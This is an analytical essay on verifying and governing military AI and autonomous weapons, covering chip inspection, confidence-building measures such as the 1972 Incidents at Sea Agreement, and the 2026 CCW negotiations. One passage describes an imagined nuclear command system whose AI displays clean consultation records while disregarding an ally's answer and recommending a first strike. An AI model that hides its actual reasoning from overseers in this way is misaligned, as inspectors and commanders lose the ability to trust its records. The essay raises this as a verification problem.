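Verification is easiest to start at large data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would gather most AI chips into monitored sites, assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the big centres are. Inspectors could count the chips, but they could not tell from the chips themselves whether past computations had been permitted or forbidden. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with uranium, whose level of enrichment inspectors can measure.

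Engineers may build controls into the chips themselves, though *Safety Features* expects this to take several years. A cryptographic proof could also show that a computer ran a particular model without revealing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that in 2024 such a proof took 803 seconds for a single run of a fairly small language model. That delay might be acceptable for spot checks, but it would be too long for a weapon in combat.

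Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting computing power for military AI alone, which would leave civilian research unrestricted. They suspect that computing power correlates more closely with danger in military systems than elsewhere, but present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test. A government could evade the limit by training a model in a civilian data centre and copying it into a weapon. The small chip that runs the model on a drone would be much harder to track than a data centre.

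Physical features are hard to disguise. Inspectors, and sometimes satellites, can see a drone's size, range and payload. They may also see its sensors, but not the program that uses them. Lamberth and Scharre therefore suggest that states worried about swarms of small attack drones could ban all armed small drones, whether or not they are autonomous. Cold War negotiators did something similar when they limited whole classes of missile, because they could not easily check which missiles carried nuclear warheads. The ban would also cover many weapons that nobody had objected to, so armies that rely on those weapons would give up more by accepting it. A state could also keep unarmed drones and fit them with explosives when war came.

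Test records would show whether a system had met an agreed standard before it entered service. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose shared standards under which each government tests its own weapons with its own staff and discloses no sensitive details. This limits the risk of openness, but a rival has to take the results on trust. A government might also choose test conditions in which its weapon performs well. A targeting system that does well in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics, even if its training data covered both. Test results also apply only to the version tested. American policy requires a new review after a substantial change to a model, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the policy does not define "substantial".

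Logs of human decisions could help verify the rule that a person must approve each attack, by recording who approved a target, what the software had recommended and how long the officer took. An average of four seconds per approval would suggest that officers were barely reviewing the recommendations. But an enemy could learn from the same log how the army chooses targets and how fast it can act, so few governments would hand it over during a conflict or soon after one. Governments could also alter the log. Fujimoto and Benz describe a subtler failure in an imagined nuclear command system. It displays perfect records of authentication and consultation with an ally, while the model behind it disregards the ally's answer and recommends a first strike. Inspectors who relied on those records would be wrong about how the system reached its recommendation.

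Conduct in use is the only item on this list that other states can often observe without permission. For instance, governments could agree on how autonomous naval vessels behave near other ships, and any captain with radar could report a breach, whichever algorithm steered the vessel. In the invented example, such a rule might need openness of only 0.1 and cost 0.2 points. It would probably also save less than a limit on the weapons themselves, because each side could keep building them and observers would learn of some violations only after the damage. Outsiders also could not observe how a nuclear command centre uses AI, and a drone's behaviour in a lawful attack may not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

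### When the software changes after the visit

If inspectors confirmed in the morning that 5,000 drones need a human operator's permission to fire, the owner could send all of them new software that night. Lamberth and Scharre call inspections a weak option unless states can solve this problem, and Coe and Vaynman's first test shows why. A battleship took years to build, so spies had many chances to notice it. A software update may take hours, and a state can prepare it in advance and install it only when a war is about to start, so there may be no violation to detect until then.

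One remedy is a device on each weapon that alerts inspectors whenever the software changes. The technology needs further development, and it would make openness more burdensome by replacing occasional visits with permanent surveillance. It could also cause false alarms. If an army repaired an ordinary software fault on the eve of a conflict, the device would send the same alert as if the army were removing human control, and a rival might prepare to strike.

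Another remedy is to fix the permitted functions in hardware, through memory that nobody can rewrite or chips designed for one task. Inspectors could then check the component and seal it. The owner might still replace the component, but changing parts in 5,000 drones takes longer and is easier to notice than sending them new software. However, this also prevents the army from improving the fixed functions. That may be acceptable for a circuit that blocks firing without a signal from an operator, but hardly for software that has to adapt to changes in an enemy's camouflage.

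### Whether partial checks are enough

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the power that AI could give a state, which explains why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. In a summary of the argument, Hochberg adds that AI models may act as agents within any system of control. If so, inspectors could establish what a government had instructed its software to do and still not know what the software would do. Fujimoto and Benz support arms control, but they agree that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They compare military AI with biological weapons, where private laboratories, widely available skills and civilian uses helped keep states from agreeing on formal verification for the Biological Weapons Convention, which states have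 notoriously violated.

Another objection is that detected violations may go unanswered. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and so keeps observing agreements that others have abandoned. This challenges the assumption in Coe and Vaynman's model that detected cheating ends the deal's benefits. If a violator expects no response, better detection does not deter it. The problem may be worse for AI, because evidence from software is easier to dispute than a photograph of a missile, and a government that would rather not react can call it inconclusive.

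Supporters of verification reply that they do not need certainty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks for large-scale AI, so that a cheat has to evade several at once. For example, three independent checks that each catch 40 per cent of violations would together catch 78 per cent. If one trick defeats two of the checks, the figure falls to 64 per cent, and a software update after inspection is likely to be such a trick. Layers therefore help most when they rely on different evidence, such as a count of chips, a sealed component and observation at sea. Each layer may also reveal something new to a rival.

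How much verification is needed also depends on the limit chosen. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowed none, because a few hidden extra weapons would make less difference. By the same reasoning, a cap on autonomous drones near a border should work with weaker verification than a worldwide ban, as long as a few undeclared drones would not decide a battle. If the owner could make thousands of remotely piloted drones autonomous overnight, the cap would have to cover those as well.

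*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inspecting military production sites as high, with a timeline of two to four years, and lists political will and loss of privacy as the likely main obstacles. It also warns that inspectors may not know which new weapons to look for. The record of older treaties suggests political will can fail even when the rules are strong. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site, but none had taken place by 2021.

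Sceptics of verification seem right about limits that depend only on what a weapon's software does, because no reliable check that rivals would accept exists yet. Their case is weaker against limits on numbers, physical features or visible conduct. Much of the optimism about technical verification comes from work on large data centres and does not carry over to cheap drones with small chips.

Better verification methods alone would not be enough. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two governments must first be open to a deal. New START expired in February 2026 even though Washington and Moscow had decades of experience verifying such treaties. Political openings may come at short notice. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty from changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible between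 adversaries, according to New Books Network. Governments could use such a moment if they had already tested a protected inspection method, since developing one might take several years.

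## Confidence-building measures and how they support one another

Rivals that will not admit inspectors may still be willing to warn each other before an exercise or answer the telephone after an accident. Such confidence-building measures can help avert an accidental war but do little to stop a planned one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1975, 35 states meeting in Helsinki agreed to exchange information about major military activities, announce them in advance and invite observers, all on a voluntary basis.

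### The measures on offer

The fullest early list of confidence-building measures for military AI is in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. They describe the benefits and drawbacks of each measure. Later work has mostly added detail to the list rather than changing it.

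Terminology comes first, because governments mean different things by "autonomous", but they do not necessarily have to agree on one definition. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) asked its members to exchange lists of their own cyber-security terms with definitions, and left a common glossary for later. States also agreed on confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon.

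Published doctrine shows a rival what officers may delegate to a machine, but such declarations can also backfire. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, are supposed to file yearly forms on their laboratories and research. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that few states file regularly and that some submit errors only because their agencies failed to coordinate. The forms are meant to reduce suspicion, but they create it when they contradict public information.

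In an exchange on testing, governments explain how they test AI systems but don't release the results. Horowitz and Scharre point out that if the exchange succeeds, a rival that learns to test well will field better weapons. A government therefore has to decide whether it is more afraid of a rival's weapons when they are reliable or when they are unreliable.

States can notify one another of the time and place of planned exercises. They can also mark autonomous craft with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal so that observers recognize them. A state can mark a craft falsely, whereas a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show missiles has to have them. Rules for encounters govern how craft behave near one another, and states could add areas that autonomous systems may not enter. But the most dangerous areas are usually claimed by two states, and either may fear that staying out would weaken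 its claim.

Incident channels connect people who can explain what is happening. They range from a hotline between leaders to a named officer in each navy. Participants in regional consultations in 2025 stressed the need for neutral and independent channels to both governments and industry, according to Yasmin Afina's summary in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026).

In May 2024, Puscas asked delegates from a varied group of states to score possible measures from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for expected impact. These are some of the average scores.

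| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share lessons from testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that might escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how legal reviews of weapons work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
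| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The differences are small, and Puscas warns that a larger group might have answered differently. Still, a government could carry out the table's most acceptable measure on its own, while the measure with the highest expected impact would require it to make a commitment. Military talks rate well on both acceptability and expected impact, probably because they address real dangers without binding anyone.

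### A stray vessel and a foreign warship

A hypothetical incident shows how the measures depend on one another. State A sends an uncrewed patrol boat into disputed waters. The boat loses its radio link, and its software turns it towards one of state B's frigates, three nautical miles away. The boat is approaching at 25 knots, so the frigate's captain has about seven minutes to respond.

The first measure, advance notice of tests, should have taken effect days earlier. If A had announced that it would test uncrewed boats in the area, the captain would have at least one innocent explanation to consider. Without that notice, a boat heading straight for the ship during a period of tension looks like an attack.

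Next the captain hails the boat and hears nothing. A marking would show that nobody is aboard to reply. But suppose the boat broadcasts a signal meaning "autonomous mode". A uses this term to mean that the boat steers itself, while B's navy uses it for a weapon that chooses its own targets, so the signal makes matters worse even though it is truthful. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal which observers trust but misunderstand may be at least as dangerous as no signal.

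The captain's headquarters now calls A on the hotline. If the captain's report takes two minutes to arrive, reaching A's duty officer takes three, and that officer needs five to identify the boat and explain what it is doing, the answer comes after ten minutes, which is three minutes too late. If a rule for encounters requires a crewed ship to turn away from an uncrewed one, and the frigate does so at 15 knots, the boat gains on it at only 10 knots. The captain then has 18 minutes, and the answer arrives in time. The rule makes the hotline useful, although neither measure refers to the other.

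The hotline also needs someone at the other end who is authorised to answer. If A's duty officer has to spend another ten minutes finding a superior who is allowed to talk to foreigners, the answer takes twenty minutes and is late again. Even an authorised officer may be unable to recall the boat, because its link is down. The officer can tell B that the boat carries no weapons and will stop after an hour without contact, but only if A's navy has that information ready and B's officers understand the terms.

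Suppose the boat passes harmlessly astern. A says the boat malfunctioned, but A would say the same if it had been testing the frigate's reactions. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (2024), Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, two of them at the AI company OpenAI, suggest that governments disclose a system's weaknesses in advance. A later claim of malfunction is then more credible if the incident fits a disclosed weakness.

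Disclosing a known fault can make a real malfunction much more believable. Suppose B's analysts initially think malfunction and provocation equally likely, and A had disclosed that its boats sometimes turn towards large ships after losing contact. The analysts put the chance of seeing this behaviour at 60 per cent if the boat malfunctioned and 10 per cent if A was provoking them. Their estimate that it malfunctioned then rises from 50 to 86 per cent. However, A could disguise a provocation by imitating the disclosed fault. If the analysts think a provocation would do so 40 per cent of the time, their estimate rises only to 60 per cent. Disclosure therefore works best for faults that the owner is visibly trying to repair, and B should not be persuaded by a second identical "malfunction".

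It is uncertain how often such incidents would escalate. Shoker and colleagues note that the reported use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine did not seem to provoke more retaliation than the use of remotely piloted drones. But the two sides there were already at war, whereas the danger in the example is that a machine starts a war.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

American and Soviet warships had a similar problem under human captains in the 1960s, when they shadowed each other closely, cut across each other's bows and sometimes collided. The American destroyer *Walker* struck Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972, at the summit that also produced SALT I. The agreement did not depend on SALT I's missile limits.

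The agreement combined several of the measures in the example. Captains had to follow the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions and use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. Each side would normally give three to five days' notice of actions that endangered ships or aircraft. After an incident, the navies exchanged information through their attachés in Washington and Moscow. Delegations also met every year to review what had gone wrong, which let officers complain about a breach before it became a diplomatic crisis.

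Horowitz and Scharre refer to the agreement's "perceived success" in reducing the risk of accidental escalation. "Perceived" is fair, because the agreement took effect as relations were improving anyway, so a fall in dangerous encounters would not by itself show that the rules had caused it. The agreement also did not regulate submerged submarines, and it could not settle disputes about where ships were allowed to be. In February 1988, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed and the United States asserted a right to pass through.

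Later agreements have a mixed record, but they may limit a clash even when they fail to prevent it. The United States and China signed one on maritime consultation in 1998 and another on air and sea encounters in 2014, yet incidents between their forces continued. India and China fought on their Himalayan border in 2020 despite several agreements meant to prevent it. But both sides generally avoided firearms, as agreements of 1996 and 2005 required, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced the number of deaths.

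### A version for craft without crews

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for air and sea. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave, and could also include notice of deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for incidents. It could be less formal than the 1972 agreement and need not be legally binding. Like other rules on visible conduct, it would not require inspectors to read anyone's software. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, also recommended confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

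Ideally, breaking a rule would hurt the state that broke it. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that each state announce a "shoot-second" posture, under which its autonomous craft fire only if someone fires at them first. If every state did this and the machines worked perfectly, none would start a fight. But if a craft wrongly concludes that it is under attack in one encounter out of 1,000, a fleet with 200 encounters a year has an 18 per cent chance each year of firing first by mistake at least once. The posture would be much safer if a craft had to be damaged before it could fire, though few navies would accept that for an expensive ship.

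Rules also fail when a new weapon makes obeying them too dangerous. For centuries, prize law governed which vessels warships and privateers could attack and how they had to treat the crews. In the First World War, submarines could not follow these rules without surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A state whose autonomous craft had to broadcast their positions would face a similar choice once fighting began. The proposed agreement is therefore most likely to work in peacetime and early in a crisis.

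CNAS later held a workshop to test the idea on an imagined confrontation in the South China Sea in 2030. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the project, reports in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* that the organisers widened the scope from autonomous craft to all uncrewed ones because an observer cannot tell from a distance which are remotely piloted. Many remotely piloted craft will probably also switch to autonomous operation when an enemy jams their signals. Under the wider scope, the captain in the example would not have had to guess which kind of boat was approaching.

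The workshop also considered a legal obstacle. The 2014 US-China agreement defines a military vessel partly by reference to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which describes a warship as having a crew, so the definition seems to leave out uncrewed vessels. In a March 2024 CNAS report, Thomas Shugart, who helped to lead the workshop, recommends amending the existing agreements between the two countries. He sees promise in rules that build on established safety practice at sea and in the air, but concedes that successful confidence-building measures have been rare. He told Breaking Defense that the negotiations were "likely to be a tough slog" and that China might be of little help.

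Civilian shipping rules offer a partial foundation for rules on uncrewed naval vessels. The International Maritime Organization's voluntary safety code for autonomous cargo ships took effect in July 2026 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*). Before that, negotiators had agreed in principle that a human master remains responsible however the ship operates, and that the collision regulations need no amendment for now, according to the marine insurers' association IUMI (*Autonomous unmanned transports*, 2025). Navies could start from the same principles. But unlike cargo ships, they may crowd a rival's vessels on purpose, and using uncrewed boats removes one reason for caution because their own sailors are no longer at risk.

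An agreement that covers only distance, signals and contact after an incident seems achievable on this evidence, and worth having even if both sides sometimes break it. Extending it to cover when a machine may open fire would be much harder, because a breach might not be visible until the machine fired.

### Adding AI to the Vienna Document

On land, the most developed model is the Vienna Document, under which OSCE members exchange military information and notify one another of large exercises. It has deteriorated badly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nicolò Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that states should nonetheless borrow its methods for AI. Miotto thinks a formal amendment is unlikely soon and proposes voluntary additions instead.

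Under the Vienna Document, members already report their defence plans, including doctrine, budgets and major purchases. They could add spending on military AI, planned systems and any related changes in doctrine. Other members may ask for clarification, and senior officers could discuss the answers at an existing seminar on doctrine. The document also requires each state to have a point of contact and to explain hazardous military incidents. Miotto imagines a surveillance drone that strays into a rival's airspace because its navigation fails. The point of contact could explain the fault before the rival treated the flight as hostile. This procedure would not cover a patrol boat, because the document leaves out warships.

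The model's weakness is that it mainly covers things people can count. An army might declare 300 tanks one year, install software that lets all of them select targets, and correctly declare 300 tanks the next year. Members must also demonstrate each new type of major weapon, but an old tank with new software may not count as one. The exchange could therefore be accurate yet omit the most important change in the force.

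States could add a column for autonomous functions, but other members would have to take the entries on trust. Miotto expects governments to refuse access to their software, and the OSCE's experience with cyber security suggests similar reluctance. Its members adopted sixteen voluntary measures between 2013 and 2016, and research on such measures finds that rivals will exchange doctrine but are unlikely to let each other watch cyber exercises.

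Miotto proposes concentrating on the equipment and the reasons for deploying it. A neighbouring state may care more about why a surveillance drone is at the border than about how well its navigation software works. This argument is convincing for an unarmed drone. If the drone carries missiles, the neighbour will also want to know what it can do without human permission, and a flight demonstration would not show that.

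### Preparation, substitute or cover

Governments that disagree about banning autonomous weapons often agree that confidence-building measures are valuable, but for different reasons. In the CCW talks, ten delegations that proposed a new protocol in 2022 insisted that such measures not replace binding law. The Non-Aligned Movement took the same view. Pakistan argued that the measures get their meaning from legal rules. Türkiye, by contrast, wanted to give them priority as part of a step-by-step approach, and Russia described their value for collective security without linking them to a treaty. The United Kingdom said that a treaty could not replace confidence-building measures, which would still be needed to put any treaty into practice.

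The British argument is right, because even a ban that everyone obeyed would leave in use many military systems whose navigation could still fail. But the argument does not answer the worry about timing, because a government that wants no limits can support talks on notification and codes of conduct year after year and present them as progress. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge a related risk that a vague code of conduct might reduce momentum for broader cooperation. The middling scores for a code in the 2024 survey may reflect this concern. Puscas suggests that some states thought a code useful but feared that promoting it would weaken their case for a treaty.

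The best precedent for the idea that these measures prepare the way for limits comes from Europe. The voluntary notifications of 1975 led to the Stockholm Document of 1986, which added verification, and then to the first Vienna Document in 1990. At Stockholm, Moscow accepted on-site inspection of military activities, a year before it signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But Gorbachev had come to power by then, and his change of policy could explain both decisions. Newer cases are less encouraging. Government experts agreed on a set of measures for outer space in 2013, but Puscas reports that attempts to carry them out have largely stalled. The OSCE's sixteen cyber security measures have not led to a treaty limiting cyber weapons.

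Some supporters of confidence-building measures do not regard limits as the goal. In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (2024), Ulrich Kühn and Heather Williams recommend informal steps between the United States and China that focus on what armed forces do. In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Romansky presents such measures as a way forward when talks on governance are deadlocked. On this view, avoiding one accidental battle would justify the effort even if no treaty followed.

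Researchers also disagree about whether the measures can work between hostile states. Miotto argues that negotiating them requires some trust already. Shoker and colleagues argue, in effect, that they require very little, because a government can withdraw at any time. They point out that Russia kept notifying the United States of missile launches after it invaded Ukraine. Each claim can be true of different measures. Launch notifications are long established and reveal little, so they may require less trust than a new exchange on how targeting software fails, which would reveal a great deal. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that Cold War measures are unlikely to succeed today unless states adapt them.

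The measures are also fragile because governments can easily withdraw from them. Puscas's 2022 framing paper lists selective implementation, deception and changes in domestic politics among the usual problems, and argues that confidence-building measures cannot replace treaties. A government may be most tempted to stop sharing information during a crisis, when its rival most needs it. Regular contact helps, since an officer who has spoken to the same counterpart every month will find it easier to call during an emergency.

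The charge that confidence-building measures serve as cover for avoiding limits is easier to judge for a particular measure than for the whole category. Common definitions, notices of tests and records of incidents would all help anyone who later drafted or monitored a limit, so a government that supplies them gives its rivals material they could use to argue for one. Publishing a national AI strategy, the most acceptable measure in Puscas's survey, gives rivals far less.

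## Whether non-binding declarations help or hinder binding rules

Some people suspect that governments adopt declared norms, like confidence-building measures, to avoid something stronger. By late 2026 there were enough texts on military AI to check this suspicion against the record of who had backed each one. Lawyers call binding rules hard law and non-binding ones soft law, but the difference is partly one of degree. Rules are harder when they are precise, when they oblige states to comply, and when a third party such as a court settles disputes. A vague treaty with no court can therefore constrain a government less than a detailed voluntary standard.

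### When soft law works against hard law

Governments sometimes treat non-binding declarations and binding treaties as alternatives. A declaration needs no ratification and is easy to revise. A treaty takes longer, but joining one shows that a government is serious, because breaking it does more damage to the government's reputation. The two can also be complements, as when states first agree on a declaration and later turn it into a treaty. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, argue that earlier scholars missed a third possibility. States that dislike a rule may promote another to weaken it, making the two rules antagonists.

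In this account, the outcome depends mainly on whether the most powerful states agree. The United States and the European Union came to agree on protecting the ozone layer and on banning the bribery of foreign officials. In both cases, treaties followed non-binding texts once EU members saw the benefit. Shaffer and Pollack suspect that scholars who expected soft law to become hard law had relied too heavily on cases like these, in which powerful states had few disagreements.

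When powerful states disagree, each is likely to turn to the forum that suits it best. The 1995 agreement on trade in services did not force the EU to open its market to American films, but it set up further talks that might have. The EU and its allies then obtained declarations on cultural diversity from the Council of Europe in 2000 and from UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in 2001. These led to a UNESCO convention in 2005, which its supporters wanted as a counterweight to the trade agreement and only the United States and Israel opposed. The convention is formally a treaty, but Shaffer and Pollack regard it as soft law in disguise because it contains no real obligations and no binding way to settle disputes. Its main use is to support arguments for applying the trade rules gently to films.

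Disagreement can also produce a single text that takes neither side. For example, American and European competition authorities differ over how to treat dominant firms, and their joint network's recommendations on the subject are very general.

Shaffer and Pollack (2011) later applied the theory to security by studying the legality of nuclear weapons and of humanitarian intervention. They found that states and campaigners had used soft-law pronouncements to undermine long-standing binding norms, which made the law less clear.

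The theory in *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) needs some adjustment to fit autonomous weapons. The usual tactic it describes is to set new soft law against existing hard law, but there is no treaty on autonomous weapons to undermine. A declaration could at most pre-empt a treaty or blur what the laws of war already require. The states also line up differently. The United States and Russia are rivals, but both oppose a treaty, while the pressure for one comes largely from smaller and middle-sized states. Shaffer and Pollack expect smaller states that resist powerful ones to rely particularly on soft law, but in this case they want hard law. The theory's prediction still applies that any text acceptable to everyone will be general, and that more demanding texts will attract only some of the states that matter.

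### The two-tier text of September 2026

The CCW's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let governments negotiate wording for three years without deciding whether it would bind them. The elements are therefore soft law that states could later make binding.

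The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, clearly shows the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Under the first tier of this working draft, as it stood in December 2025, states could not use a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot be used in keeping with the laws of war. Nor could they use one whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit. The draft would also bar states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported criticism of this exception, which would let a state keep a few of the weapons it had agreed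 to ban.

The second tier covers every other autonomous weapon. Under the draft, states should keep each one under a responsible chain of command and limit its types of target, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of attacks it can make on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, even through machine learning. Operators should be able to switch it off in time, or it should disable itself.

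In a hypothetical case, a drone searches for military lorries, and its software mistakes one civilian lorry in a hundred for a target. If three civilian lorries an hour pass through every 10 square kilometres, a drone that searches 60 square kilometres for five hours will meet 90 of them and has about a 60 per cent chance of attacking at least one. If the commander confines it to 10 square kilometres for one hour, it will meet three, and the chance falls to about 3 per cent. The first mission might well fall under the ban on effects that nobody can limit, while the second might be lawful even with the same drone and software. For many weapons, whether the first tier's prohibition applies therefore depends on the restrictions in the second tier.

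The choice of verbs therefore matters. The draft used "it is prohibited" for the main bans but mostly "should" for the restrictions. The bans add little to existing law, since an attack with an indiscriminate weapon is already illegal. Most of the new content is in the restrictions, where the obligation is weaker. Governments disagree even about how new the requirement of human control is. Bruun and colleagues report that in the 2025 talks, Austria and Pakistan held that the laws of war already imply it, while the United States regarded control and judgement as useful guidance and not a legal requirement.

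Negotiators cut back the text in the final week. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version still restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement. But it no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or any international law other than the laws of war. It also omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

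The last of these cuts may matter most. In a working paper that August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) had singled out two provisions that it argued together put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice: a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, and a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Without the second provision, a government can still promise to anticipate what its drone will do, but the text gives it less guidance on what properties the drone needs to make that possible.

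Delegations also agreed on how to characterise lethal autonomous weapons, after a decade without agreement. Paragraph 25 describes such a weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without an operator intervening. This excludes decision-support systems. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". That wording excluded, for example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Sari argues that under the new wording, any sensor in a network that might feed an autonomous weapon could count as part of it, and might then require legal review.

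The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, recorded some further understandings, which appear in an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Under these understandings, a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a class set by officers is included. The chair distinguished this from an attack on a particular formation that the officers have identified themselves. Such statements spare a treaty conference from having to argue over these points, provided that its delegations still accept them.

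### The Political Declaration and the REAIM documents

The other texts cover military AI in general and were not meant to be binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. Governments that endorse it undertake to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, and take steps against unintended bias. They should also give each system a well-defined purpose, test it throughout its life, train its users not to trust it blindly, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not prohibit any weapon. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version dropped this.

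The REAIM summits have produced three documents. The call to action issued in The Hague in February 2023 was the most general, affirming that humans remain responsible for the use of military AI and inviting governments to write national strategies and share what they learned. The blueprint agreed in Seoul in September 2024 went further, covering testing, legal review and confidence-building measures. It also restored the clause on nuclear weapons that the United States had removed from its own declaration. The document from A Coruña in February 2026 focused on putting these principles into practice through risk assessments, clear chains of command, training, and exchanges of information on national oversight where security allows.

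As the REAIM documents became more specific, they lost supporters, first China and then the United States.

| Text | Date of count | States in support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | about 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | about 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Political Declaration | November 2024 | 58 | Yes | No | No |
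| Joint statement for negotiations on the CCW draft | September 2025 | 42 | No | No | No |
| REAIM document, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 | No | No | No |
| CCW elements | September 2026 | Consensus of the parties | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Political Declaration had about 30 endorsers at the beginning of November 2023 and almost twice as many within a year, but by July 2026 the United States had suspended work on it. Roughly two-thirds of the states attending in Seoul backed the blueprint, while 35 of 85 (41 per cent) backed the document in A Coruña. The documents' growing detail is only one possible reason for the drop. A new American administration took office between the two meetings, and strained relations between Washington and its allies may have made some governments reluctant to sign anything without the United States.

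By contrast, support for negotiating on the CCW draft grew. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces the increase from the 42 countries Brazil spoke for in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. Human Rights Watch puts the final figure at 76, including 70 CCW parties, or about 55 per cent of the convention's 128 members. Support for a treaty in any forum is higher still. During the November review conference, Stop Killer Robots ran the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

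The figures of 42 states and 128 parties do not measure quite the same thing. The 42 states had not specified whether the instrument should be binding. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements, but consensus in the CCW means only that no party objected, and the parties clearly did not agree on the purpose of those elements.

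### A step towards a treaty or a way round one

One argument for non-binding declarations is that a state whose army has learned to test its systems, train its officers and review new weapons under a voluntary text would find it easier to join a treaty with the same requirements. Declarations also let negotiators try out wording while little is at stake. As the CCW talks entered their last phase, Le Poidevin (2026) described their aim in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* as a non-binding text that could lead to negotiations on prohibitions and regulations.

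The argument against non-binding declarations is that they can reduce the pressure on governments to accept a treaty. A government that voters and allies are pushing to act can sign a declaration and point to it as progress. It can also argue that the voluntary text should have time to work first. If enough governments do this, the treaty loses supporters it would otherwise have had.

Both mechanisms can operate on the same government. Suppose a middle-sized power would lose 8 points in goodwill by doing nothing, and 6 points in military freedom and money by joining a treaty. If those are its only options, it joins the treaty. Now suppose it can also sign a declaration that takes 1 point to carry out and prevents 5 of the 8 points of lost goodwill. Signing leaves a total loss of 4 points, so the government signs the declaration and stays out of the treaty. A few years later, its armed forces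 have built the testing ranges and trained the lawyers that the treaty would require. The government then joins the treaty if this has reduced the loss from joining to 3 points, but keeps only the declaration if the loss has fallen to just 5.

A leading military power might lose 20 by joining the treaty. It would refuse to join with or without a declaration, so signing one does not reduce support for the treaty. Any harm should therefore appear among middle-sized powers that might otherwise have supported binding rules.

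So far, non-binding declarations do not appear to have caused a general decline in support for binding rules. France, Germany, Italy and Sweden endorsed the Political Declaration and also joined the 2025 statement in favour of negotiations. Austria, which leads the campaign for a treaty in the General Assembly, endorsed the declaration too. Support for negotiations kept growing after most of the declarations had appeared. A few governments might still have pressed harder for a treaty without the declarations.

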